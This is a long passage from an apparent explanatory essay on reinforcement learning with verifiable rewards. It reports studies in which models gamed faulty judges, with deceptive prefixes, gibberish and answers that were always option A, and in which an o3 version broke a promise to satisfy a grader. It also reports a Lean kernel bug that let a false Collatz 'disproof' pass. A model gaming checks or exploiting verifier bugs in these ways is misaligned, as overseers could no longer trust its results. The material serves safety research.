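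The researchers therefore added a small language model as a second judge, which checked only the answers that the rules had rejected. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 55.1% on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with the rules alone, and 58.3% when trained with the second judge as well.

They then trained the judge to be more accurate. Among answers that the rules had rejected, it now accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. Yet in a training run that used the new judge, the reward jumped after about 450 iterations while the true success rate, as judged by GPT-4o, did not. Accuracy then fell and the run collapsed. The model had learned to produce outputs that the judge wrongly accepted, such as a single opening brace or a long stretch of gibberish. The run with the original, less accurate judge showed no such divergence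 or collapse.

Huang and colleagues measured accuracy on answers written by ordinary models, which rarely answer a mathematics question with a brace. Training moved the model towards outputs that were almost absent from that test, which is the danger of a small average error described in the previous section. To look for such weaknesses, the researchers attached 13 kinds of deceptive answer to about 470 problems. An opening phrase like "as an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct" fooled the original judge 21.7% of the time and the trained one 35.0%. The trained judge was more vulnerable to five of the six kinds of attack they report in detail. The exception was gibberish, which fooled the original judge 20.8% of the time and the trained one 10.6%, but it was still one of the two tricks the model found in training. A model can exploit a trick that works one time in ten if it can find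 the cases that work and repeat them.

A judge can be both accurate and hard to trick. Two judges from another project, xVerify, give a verdict without writing out any reasoning first. The larger one was far more accurate than the trained judge, and none of the six attacks fooled it more than 1.1% of the time. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives an attacker something to disrupt. They didn't train a model against the larger xVerify judge for long enough to learn whether the model would find a trick of its own.

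Despite the collapse, the best saved version of the model from that run scored 59.9% by GPT-4o's marking, compared with 58.4% for the run with rules alone. A developer who had stopped training in time would have had a better model than rules alone produced, but knowing when to stop required a comparison with GPT-4o's marking. GPT-4o is an imperfect standard, though it agreed closely with two people on a sample of 200 answers.

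Gupta and Joshi describe similar collapses with other language-model judges. In one experiment they review, 94% of a model's outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. In another, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

### Why some studies find noisy checks harmless

In other studies, by contrast, models learn well from checks that are often wrong. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems. With a set probability, they reversed every test result in a group of outputs, so that passes counted as failures and failures as passes. The model averaged a score of 0.890 with no reversals, stayed within 0.01 of that with up to 20% of groups reversed, and lost about 0.02 with 30%. At 40% the score dropped substantially. The study used only 90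 test problems and a few runs for each setting, so the real loss at 20% could be as large as 0.03.

Reversing a group turns each output's training score into its negative. If this happens with probability p, the average score is (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, times what it would be without reversals. At 20%, the average score keeps the correct sign and 60% of its size, which is why so much noise has so little effect.

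The pattern of the noise matters as well as its amount. When the researchers corrupted 10% of results, the model's best score was 0.864 if they corrupted outputs individually and 0.891 if they corrupted whole groups, though they did only two runs with individually corrupted outputs.

The corruption in these experiments is random and changes each time training returns to a problem, so no wrong program passes reliably. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial noise does not represent the lasting blind spots of real checks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* makes this its main objection to such experiments, because a weak set of tests makes the same errors on every pass over the data.

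In the same paper, Plesner and colleagues also tested more realistic errors by replacing the Python tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its score peaked at only 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the reward from the judge rose, which is a familiar pattern. The researchers ran each judge only once and do not claim to have identified a trick that the model used.

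Random errors also lower accuracy. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), rejecting 10% of correct answers at random lowered a small model's average on six benchmarks from 48.4 to 47.8, and accepting 10% of wrong ones lowered it to 46.8. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that such errors mostly slow learning, so more training should make up the loss. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues tested that prediction in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026). They trained two small models on school mathematics with random errors in both directions and kept increasing the number of attempts per question. The gap in accuracy persisted despite the large increase in computing power. Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which one model reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards of 40% of questions reversed, against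 76% without noise, while another collapsed with 30% reversed. The theory predicts only slower learning in both cases.

Egashira and colleagues studied systematic errors, meaning errors that repeat. In the arithmetic experiment described earlier, where any answer containing "python" passed, the model began to write Python-like code and invent the number it would have printed, instead of just adding the word to a correct solution, so its accuracy collapsed. When the word was "Certainly", the same model put it in front of mostly sound arithmetic and reached 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a clean check. It stopped improving because right and wrong answers now both passed.

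To find out what separates these cases, the researchers repeated the experiment with dozens of three-word phrases, one training run for each. They recorded how often the untrained model used the phrase, and whether answers that contained it were better or worse than its average. Four of the runs illustrate the result:

| Phrase that always passes | Share of outputs at the start | Answers with the phrase | Final true score |
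|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | Worse than average | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | Worse than average | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | Better than average | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | Better than average | 0.72 |

Training collapses when a phrase that tends to occur with bad answers is common. In the "reason step by" run, the model ended up repeating the question's instructions. If such a phrase is rarer, correct answers can spread faster and the phrase disappears. Phrases that tend to occur with good answers spread along with them, even if they start out rare, until every answer passes and the reward provides no further training signal. This spread is an example of the leakage term in the theory of the hacked share, where learning to answer correctly also makes an accepted error more likely.

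The harm depends on the model as well as the check. A different small model, already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training and learned as well as it would have without the fault. The original model also stopped exploiting the fault when answers containing "python" passed only half the time, because correct answers always passed.

A check's measured faults don't fully predict how much damage training against it will do. In Arunkumar and colleagues' runs, selection error was a better predictor than the plain error rate. But selection error measures only the check, and in the "python" case the same check ruined one model and left another unharmed. The damage also varied widely across their repeat runs, even though the check's measured faults had not changed.

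Egashira and colleagues also tried using a perfect check for some of the training steps. When the fault caused a plateau, using the perfect check in one step out of every ten was enough to restore most of the lost accuracy. The "python" run needed it in one step out of every two to avoid collapse. In most cases, though, the model kept using the phrase in nearly every output. It had learned to give right answers to pass the perfect check and to include the phrase to pass the faulty one.

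## A game agent that learned the wrong goal from a correct reward

Errors in the check caused most of the damage in those experiments, but the convergence claim is about a check with no errors left. In one video game, the reward was correct in every training episode, yet the agent learned to pursue a different goal.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to measure how well agents handle levels they have never seen. The agent starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin is at the far right. Obstacles in between kill the agent on contact. A program generates the levels, and the only reward is for collecting the coin.

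Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the game to test what goal an agent learns. They trained a neural network on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, with only the pixels on the screen as input. The coin was worth 10 points and was always next to the wall at the right-hand end of the level. The agent was rewarded only if it reached the coin, so H, as defined earlier, was empty.

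The trained agent finished these levels reliably. The researchers then gave it levels with the coin in a random reachable place. It still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent that got stuck would have failed for lack of skill instead.

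An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. In a later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent that ignored the coin got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent had learned to run right or to reach the wall where the coin used to be. They made the end wall permeable, and all 114 times that the agent reached it, it went through and kept going right. The network's critic, the part that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. In place of the coin, the part that chose actions had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value being near the wall, even though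 both were trained together on the same reward.

Agents became much more likely to go for the coin when just 2% of training levels had it in a random place, and larger shares helped further. If an agent that only runs right still hits the coin in over half of those levels, as it did in the rerun, it loses reward in less than 1% of all training episodes. That small loss was enough for training to favour the right goal.

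A maze experiment in the same paper shows that a little variety in training is not always enough. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner still went there when the researchers moved the cheese. They then trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around that corner, and the agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

### Why equal reward leaves the aim open

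The general argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose that two aims earn the same reward in every training episode.
2. Training strengthens whatever produced the rewarded behaviour, and the reward is its only information about which behaviour the developers want.
3. The reward therefore gives neither aim an advantage.
4. Other things decide which aim the model ends up with, including what it started with, which aim is easier to learn, and what it learned first.
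5. In a new situation where the two aims call for different actions, the model may follow either.

None of these steps requires an error in the reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain more generally that two settings of a network's parameters can both score well in training but behave differently elsewhere. The network's built-in tendencies and random effects determine which one training finds. Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a model when its behaviour is consistent with pursuing that goal, without assuming that the model represents the goal internally or desires it.

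Experiments support each of the factors in step 4. On the starting point, models in *Countdown-Code* (2026) learned from example solutions and then trained with RLVR against a check that they could cheat. Most models had no strong tendency to cheat by default, but when 5% of the example solutions cheated, that was enough to make most models start cheating. Because the check was faulty, this is evidence only that earlier training can determine which of two ways of earning a reward a model learns.

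It can be hard to guess which aim is easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had mostly learned the colour. But in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained similar agents to reach coloured shapes and found that shape tended to matter more than colour.

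Brown and Young also studied the effect of training order. They trained 96 agents on one goal object and then on another, and measured which objects the agents preferred in mazes containing two objects. After the second stage, agents still preferred features of the first goal, even when the second goal lacked them. When the goals shared a feature, such as being red, the second stage strengthened the agents' preference for that feature, and they developed a much weaker preference for the new feature than they otherwise would have. Reversing the stages could change the final preferences considerably.

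The coding agent described earlier, which trains only on complete tests, is an example of this, since it earns the same reward whether it aims at working software or at acceptance. Under a faulty check, an agent that aims at acceptance can earn more, because it is also rewarded for errors that the check accepts. Mallen and Shlegeris describe this disadvantage for honest work in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). In their model, a motivation gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes in training leads training to strengthen it. When the reward is flawed, the motivation that developers intended is not among the most successful. A complete check removes that disadvantage but leaves the intended motivation tied with others, including seeking reward for its own sake, seeking some long-term goal that the AI can advance only if training preserves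 it, and a patchwork of narrow drives that together produce the rewarded behaviour.

To predict which of the tied motivations a model will end up with, Mallen and Shlegeris consider other influences, such as how likely pretraining on human text makes a motivation, how simple it is, and how much reasoning it takes to act on. Some of these may favour the intended motivation, since developers can describe it to the model in plain language. They support their framework with argument rather than experiment. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), warns that the framework omits the effect of a model's own reflection, which might matter more than anything it includes.

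### Language models that learned to choose option A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a version of CoinRun for language models. They turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into four-option multiple-choice questions and always put the correct answer at option A. They rewarded models for choosing the correct option and for following the required format, so every rewarded choice was right. But a model could earn the reward either by solving the problem or by always choosing A. They trained control models on the same questions with the options shuffled.

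On new questions with shuffled options, the control version of Qwen2.5-1.5B answered about 67% correctly. The version trained with the correct answer at A chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right, close to chance. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%. The larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems, despite receiving the same reward.

Some models still worked out the right answer but chose option A. For example, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated a price difference of $2, which was option D, but answered A. The table shows how often GPT-4.1-mini judged that a model's working supported the right answer but its choice was wrong.

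| Model | Options shuffled in training | Answer always at A in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2% | 29% |

A stricter test, which required the correct number at the end of the working, gave lower figures, such as 19% for Qwen2.5-3B. By both measures, the models could still solve the problem but no longer used the result to choose.

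The habit could spread beyond mathematics. Qwen2.5-1.5B also chose A on 72–80% of 50 questions about subjects such as biology and logic, compared with 24–32% for the control versions. Asked to choose between a career of killing people and one of honest work, it chose killing in 84% of samples when that was option A and in none when it was option B. After 200 more training steps with shuffled options, it still chose killing 70% of the time when that was option A.

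The check never accepted a wrong choice, so this is close to the limit case. But the shortcut was unusually easy to find. In the first stage of training, the models also had to answer with a letter and no working, which may have favoured the shortcut before they had a chance to reason. The experiment shows that a correct reward can teach the wrong policy, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

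The reward also leaves open whether a model uses its written reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, with a rule-based program scoring only the final answer. To measure how much the answer depended on the reasoning, they cut the reasoning short at each point and asked for the answer immediately. The causal importance of the reasoning is

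CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k = 1, …, T.

T is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the reasoning, and p_k is the probability of the model's final answer after the first k tokens. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the two probabilities differ. If the model's answer is fixed before it starts to write, every p_k equals p_T and the measure is zero.

Causal importance fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. Sufficiency, which measures whether another model reaches the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the reasoning and the question together, fell on 17 tasks. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, models trained to answer without any reasoning did about 0.05 better on average. Low causal importance may therefore mean only that the model did not need the reasoning, but someone reading that reasoning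 would still learn little about how the model reached its answer.

As with aims, the starting point mattered. If the reasoning was more important on a task before training, it tended to be more important afterwards. For eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero, the researchers first trained the model on reasoning written by a stronger model. With 64 examples, causal importance ended at about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without the examples, although the outcome reward was the same.

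### What happens when the check is missing

Which of two aims a model has matters in practice unless both lead to the same actions wherever people use the model. The training check is usually absent in those settings. A customer who asks for new software rarely has tests that cover everything it should do, and any tests they do have will differ from those used in training. A later section describes coding models that still look for leaked answers after developers have closed the leaks.

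Unlike a model that aims at the outcome, a model that aims at a grader's approval has no target when there is no check. As Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, this leaves nothing to tie its behaviour to what the developers intended. Mallen and Shlegeris think such a model might instead act on the possibility that it is still in training. It would then keep behaving well only while it believed that someone might be grading it.

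To test whether models follow graders, Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what the models believe. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, while the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

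The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning for capabilities, without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. By the later stage, the model's honesty on this task depended heavily on what it had learned the grader rewarded. The researchers had no complete check for comparison, so gaps in o3's training rewards may have caused some or all of the increase between the two versions. They also cannot rule out that an unnoticed difference between the documents affected the results.

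### Whether more varied training would settle the aim

Moving the coin in a few levels worked because the reward moved with it. Developers can separate many other unintended aims from the intended one in the same way. For example, if a model has learned to satisfy only the tests it can see, they can grade it on hidden tests that cover more, and it will lose reward when it pursues the narrower aim.

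However, randomly varying the training levels can produce too few that separate the right goal from a wrong one. If only one level in 1,000 does so, an agent with the wrong goal loses at most 0.1% of the average reward, and training may barely correct it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that instead minimises the agent's largest shortfall on any level, compared with the best possible result there. That shortfall is large on the one separating level. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the largest shortfall. In simple grid worlds, existing methods based on this idea were more robust than random variation, though they did not always find the policy that minimises the largest shortfall.

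Neither method can easily separate achieving the outcome from passing the check that sets the reward. The two always occur together if the check is complete. A gap in the check lets one occur without the other, but the reward still depends on passing. Situations without a check would also separate them, but they provide no reward to learn from. Højmark and colleagues doubt that wider training alone is enough, because a model that correctly predicts its grader can score as well as one that does what its developers intend.

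Developers can still look for the difference outside training. Mallen and Shlegeris describe tests that credibly offer a model high reward for behaviour its developers clearly do not want. A model that seeks reward for its own sake would accept. But one that seeks deployment for some other purpose would have a reason to refuse, so refusing would not prove that a model had the intended aim.

### Agents that pursue neither the reward nor the check

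A model may also end up pursuing neither acceptance nor reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. Turner argues that common training methods do not generally produce such agents, because a reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its ability to recognise rubbish and tendency to pick it up. The robot might later learn that a button delivers the reward, but if computations about the button never led to reward in training, training has given it no tendency to press the button. Turner says that selecting for high reward doesn't change this, since it selects equally for anything that always accompanies the reward.

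The game agents fit this account. The CoinRun agent ran past the only source of reward in the level. Shah and colleagues describe another agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that used the wrong order, the agent followed the new partner and kept losing reward, even though it could observe each loss.

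These cases weaken the prediction that training will produce an agent that pursues its reward, but they don't support the prediction that it will produce one that pursues the outcome, since the agent that learned to run right pursued neither. Language models differ from these agents because their pretraining includes text about tests, graders and rewards. Turner later acknowledged that this could lead models to have reward-focused thoughts early in reinforcement learning, and that training could then strengthen them. Højmark and colleagues found such reasoning in the two versions of o3, which wrote about what a grader would want in 30–32% of their transcripts on tests designed to reveal it.

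## Mathematical proofs checked by machine

If only a correct proof can pass a check, it matters less whether a model is optimizing for a correct proof or for passing the check. Formal mathematics comes closer to meeting this condition than any other field in which developers use verifiable rewards. Its checkers are proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language. Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, as Hales writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013, and its shared library, Mathlib, now holds nearly 300,000 theorems.

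Until recently, people had to translate proofs into such a language by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took roughly 20 work-years. In 2026, AI models became able to do most of this work. Anthropic's system took 11 days to produce a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

### What a pass guarantees

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, much as 7 is an object of the type "whole number". If h is a proof that A implies B, and a is a proof of A, then applying h to a gives a proof of B. Lean accepts this step only after confirming that a has the type A. A long proof consists of many such steps nested inside one another, and the part of Lean that checks them is called the kernel.

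People rarely write these objects by hand. They write short commands, called tactics, that search for the steps and assemble the object. A tactic or an AI model that writes tactics can be faulty, but the kernel checks only the finished object. Lecture notes from MIT describe the kernel as the only component that users must trust, and everything else as "untrusted search".

When the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the standard axioms, provided the author has not added others or used the keyword "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof. A program can check for both. The standard axioms cause little concern. Hales cites a 1997 result that translates a close relative of Lean's foundations into ordinary set theory with some extra axioms about very large sets.

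If the outcome is "this formal statement follows from these axioms", a kernel without bugs never accepts a bad proof, however long the proof or capable the model. H, the set of accepted errors, is therefore empty for every statement. The kernel also rejects a lot of good mathematics, including every correct proof in plain English.

A Lean file can run code while Lean processes it, which gives a dishonest author other ways to get a pass, such as redefining what the word "theorem" does. Lean's *Comparator* is a tool for judging proofs from untrusted authors. Someone reliable writes the statement to be proved in a separate file. Comparator processes the submitted solution in a sandbox, exports the result as plain data that cannot run code, and compares it with the trusted statement. The kernel then checks the exported proof.

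### Two results where passing was enough

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which send each point to a point whose coordinates are polynomials in the original coordinates. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if a polynomial map's determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial map reverses it.

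On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions and credited Anthropic's Claude Fable with work leading to it. The counterexample is a polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends several points to the same place, so it has no inverse. Monash Lens' *hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx* (2026) explains that the formula was easy to verify because it fits into one social media post. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) checked it in the proof assistant Isabelle, and Lean versions appeared the same day. Any polynomial map that has a constant non-zero Jacobian determinant and sends two points to the same place refutes the conjecture, so a model rewarded for meeting these conditions can't get the reward without finding a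 real counterexample.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is a harder case because no person could judge the proof by reading it. Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), the proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean and passes six checkers. The hypothesis is short, so mathematicians can check what Claude proved without reading the proof.

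### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

A kernel is also a program, so it can have bugs. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted a false proof about the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1.

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance and without using "sorry". Lean accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, Lean's name for a statement that can never be true, and reported the bug. De Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the developers had a fix ready one hour later. Lean (2026) released the corrected version, 4.32.2, the same day and warned that the bug could be exploited even against Comparator.

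A proof of False is the worst error a kernel can accept, because every statement follows from a contradiction, including both the Collatz conjecture and its negation. A single bug that allows such a proof therefore puts a proof of every false statement into H. The bug also works every time, so training can amplify it.

The bug was in how the kernel handled a complicated kind of recursive data type. The kernel dropped part of a definition before checking it, so it could miss an invalid expression there. The disproof also passed an older version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. Nanoda did inspect the part that Lean's kernel dropped, but the older version had an unrelated bug that made it accept the kind of invalid expression used in the disproof. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and nanoda's developers had fixed it about a week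 earlier.

The significance of this case depends on whether the AI found this route while honestly trying to settle the conjecture or because someone had asked it to look for bugs. De Moura records only that Kumar had AI assistance. Kumar thinks the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. The LessWrong post *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* credits Kumar with finding the bug and using it "cheekily" to launch a company, whose product relies on a different proof checker. That suggests a deliberate demonstration, although neither account gives the instructions the AI received. The case is good evidence that a model can help build an invalid proof that two checkers both accept, but not that a model did so unprompted in order to pass.

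### How well the defences hold

People found more bugs by using AI models to look for them. Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of False in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, but none in Lean's official kernel. Later models had more success with Lean. Three days before Kumar's disproof appeared, Lean 4.32.1 fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not affect Comparator. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove False, which the developers blocked in August. One of them required at least 18GB of free memory because it worked by making a counter overflow.

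Bugs outside the kernel can mislead people too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean displaying its usual blue tick marks next to a nonsensical proof. A bug in a function that cuts up strings caused this.

Running several kernels is an obvious defence. If two checkers each independently accepted one false proof in 1,000, both would accept only one in a million. But an attacker can search for a proof that passes both, as the Collatz disproof did, and the checkers may share mistakes. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the Collatz bug because that part of it was modelled on the official kernel. Nanoda also accepted a false proof based on one of Selsam's three bugs, according to the notes for Lean 4.33.1.

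When Paulson wrote *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), five days after the disproof appeared, he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had let through. The evidence since then is more favourable to independent checkers. OpenAI's cybersecurity model found several other mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. It also caught both attacks that an OpenAI agent built from another of Selsam's bugs, according to the notes for Lean 4.34.0. Paulson would rather have a smaller kernel. Lean's has recursive data types built in, whereas Isabelle's developers derive them from a few basic principles outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot lead to a contradiction.

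Lean's developers have added more kernels and proved properties of them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional kernels, included with Lean since October 2026, that a single command runs alongside the official one. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that its checking algorithm can't accept a proof of False if set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and that proof under close human supervision. The official kernel checked the proof, so the guarantee still depends slightly on the program it is meant to back up. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also introduce errors, so a version written in Rust checks the same proofs. The system can't yet handle the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

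All three of Selsam's bugs required specially built input, so a mathematician writing an ordinary proof would not run into them by accident. But a model that can look for kernel bugs on request might also come across one in training, during a long run of impossible problems.

The LessWrong post announces a $256 bet on this danger. One author, Max, expects that within a year an AI-written proof of a significant result will pass Comparator and survive at least 48 hours of expert attention before anyone finds the flaw. Thomas, who works on Lean's own tools, bets against it. Both expect models to cheat, but they disagree about whether the cheating would stay hidden. Thomas points out that experts can examine the exported proof safely and in many ways, and that false proofs tend to be brittle. For instance, when the malformed definition from the Collatz disproof is written as ordinary Lean code,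 Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel.

This is a good argument about mathematics, where a flaw found after two days does little harm. In training, however, the model is rewarded as soon as the proof passes, and finding the flaw later doesn't undo what the model has learned unless the developers go back to an earlier version. Max also notes that it is unclear whether OpenAI found all of its Lean bugs deliberately or discovered some through reward hacking.

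### Proving the wrong theorem

Even a perfect kernel would check only the formal statement, which may not be the one people meant. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, built an example from Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. In effect, the formal version requires two primes whose sum, minus the target, equals zero. With ordinary subtraction this would be equivalent to the conjecture, but Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives zero. The primes 3 and 3 therefore work for every even target from 6 upwards. For example, if the target is 20, Lean evaluates 6 − 20 as 0.

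All six kernel checks in the online version of Comparator correctly accepted the proof, since the formal statement follows from the axioms. But when Karazoupis checked 999,998 targets with ordinary integers, the pair was wrong for all of them except 6.

Karazoupis made this error on purpose, but similar ones happen by accident. Tao described one in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (January 2026). An AI tool had translated an inequality into Lean using whole-number division, in which 3/2 is 1, so n^(3/2) became n. Nobody noticed until AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, had quickly resolved the wrong inequality. Tao blamed the mistake on not reviewing the translation carefully enough.

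Some wrong statements are harmless because nobody can prove them. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that does not exclude zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, and no proof of it will pass. The dangerous mistakes are those that make a theorem easier, because when problems are hard, the statements with these mistakes are the most likely to be proved. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 open problems have a mistake that makes them trivial, and that a model can prove one in 1,000 of the others. It will prove about 11 statements, 10 of them misstated.

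Mismatches are common in practice. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. For about 38 (13%) of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is one of the paper's corollaries. The 13% measures how often a reader would be wrong to take "comes with Lean code" to mean that Lean had checked the main result. It does not measure failed translations, because OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main results.

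Reading the statement usually reveals such problems, but some statements are very long. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, and the company Axiom has produced a machine-checked proof of it. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and according to Xena, nobody is known to have claimed to check all of the harder ones. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, because a list with a group missing would make the theorem false and therefore unprovable. But a definition that is too broad would make the theorem weaker, and the proof would still pass the check.

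Checking a theorem in Lean also doesn't verify a written proof of it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, examined OpenAI's proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. They show that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem as stated in Lean, but it isn't evidence that the written proof is correct. An AI system translating a written proof into Lean can produce a proof that Lean accepts by replacing a faulty step with a different, valid one. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Like Rice's theorem, this result rules out a universal procedure, but it doesn't stop a careful reader from checking a particular statement.

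How much this matters for training depends on who writes the statement. If developers fix it in advance, Comparator can hold the model to it, and the model benefits only from mistakes the developers have already made. If the model writes both the statement and the proof, choosing an easier theorem is a way to earn the reward. (Formal specifications of programs raise the same problem.)

### Proofs that nobody understands

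Mathematicians want more from a proof than to know that a theorem is true. For example, they may want the result to be new, which the kernel doesn't check. Novaknown reports that Tao has tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and that 14 of them turned out to be in earlier papers.

Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true, and nobody can yet explain Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A reward for passing the kernel's check does not favour clear or short proofs. When the company Math Inc. used AI to formalise the proof of the best way to pack spheres in 24 dimensions, the first version had about 500,000 lines. Pruning later cut it to about 200,000, and the kernel accepted both versions.

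STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its submission rules because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, as its programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026). Under the experimental rules, authors may submit at most five papers, submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. The video tests whether an author understands the work, which Lean cannot do, but it is a far weaker check because an author could rehearse an explanation written by an AI model.

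## Programs proved correct against a formal specification

Unlike a famous conjecture, a new program usually doesn't come with a statement that many people have read. Someone has to write a specification of what the program should do, and a proof is only as useful as that specification. If the specification is weak, even a perfectly reliable checker will accept bad programs, and training can teach a model to write them.

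### How Dafny checks a program

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. For each routine, a programmer states what must be true of its inputs (preconditions, marked "requires") and what must then be true of its result (postconditions, marked "ensures"). *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine that adds up the whole numbers from 0 to n. Its precondition is n ≥ 0, and its postcondition is that the result s equals n(n + 1)/2. The code starts with i and s at 0, then repeatedly increases i by 1 and adds the new i to s, until i reaches n.

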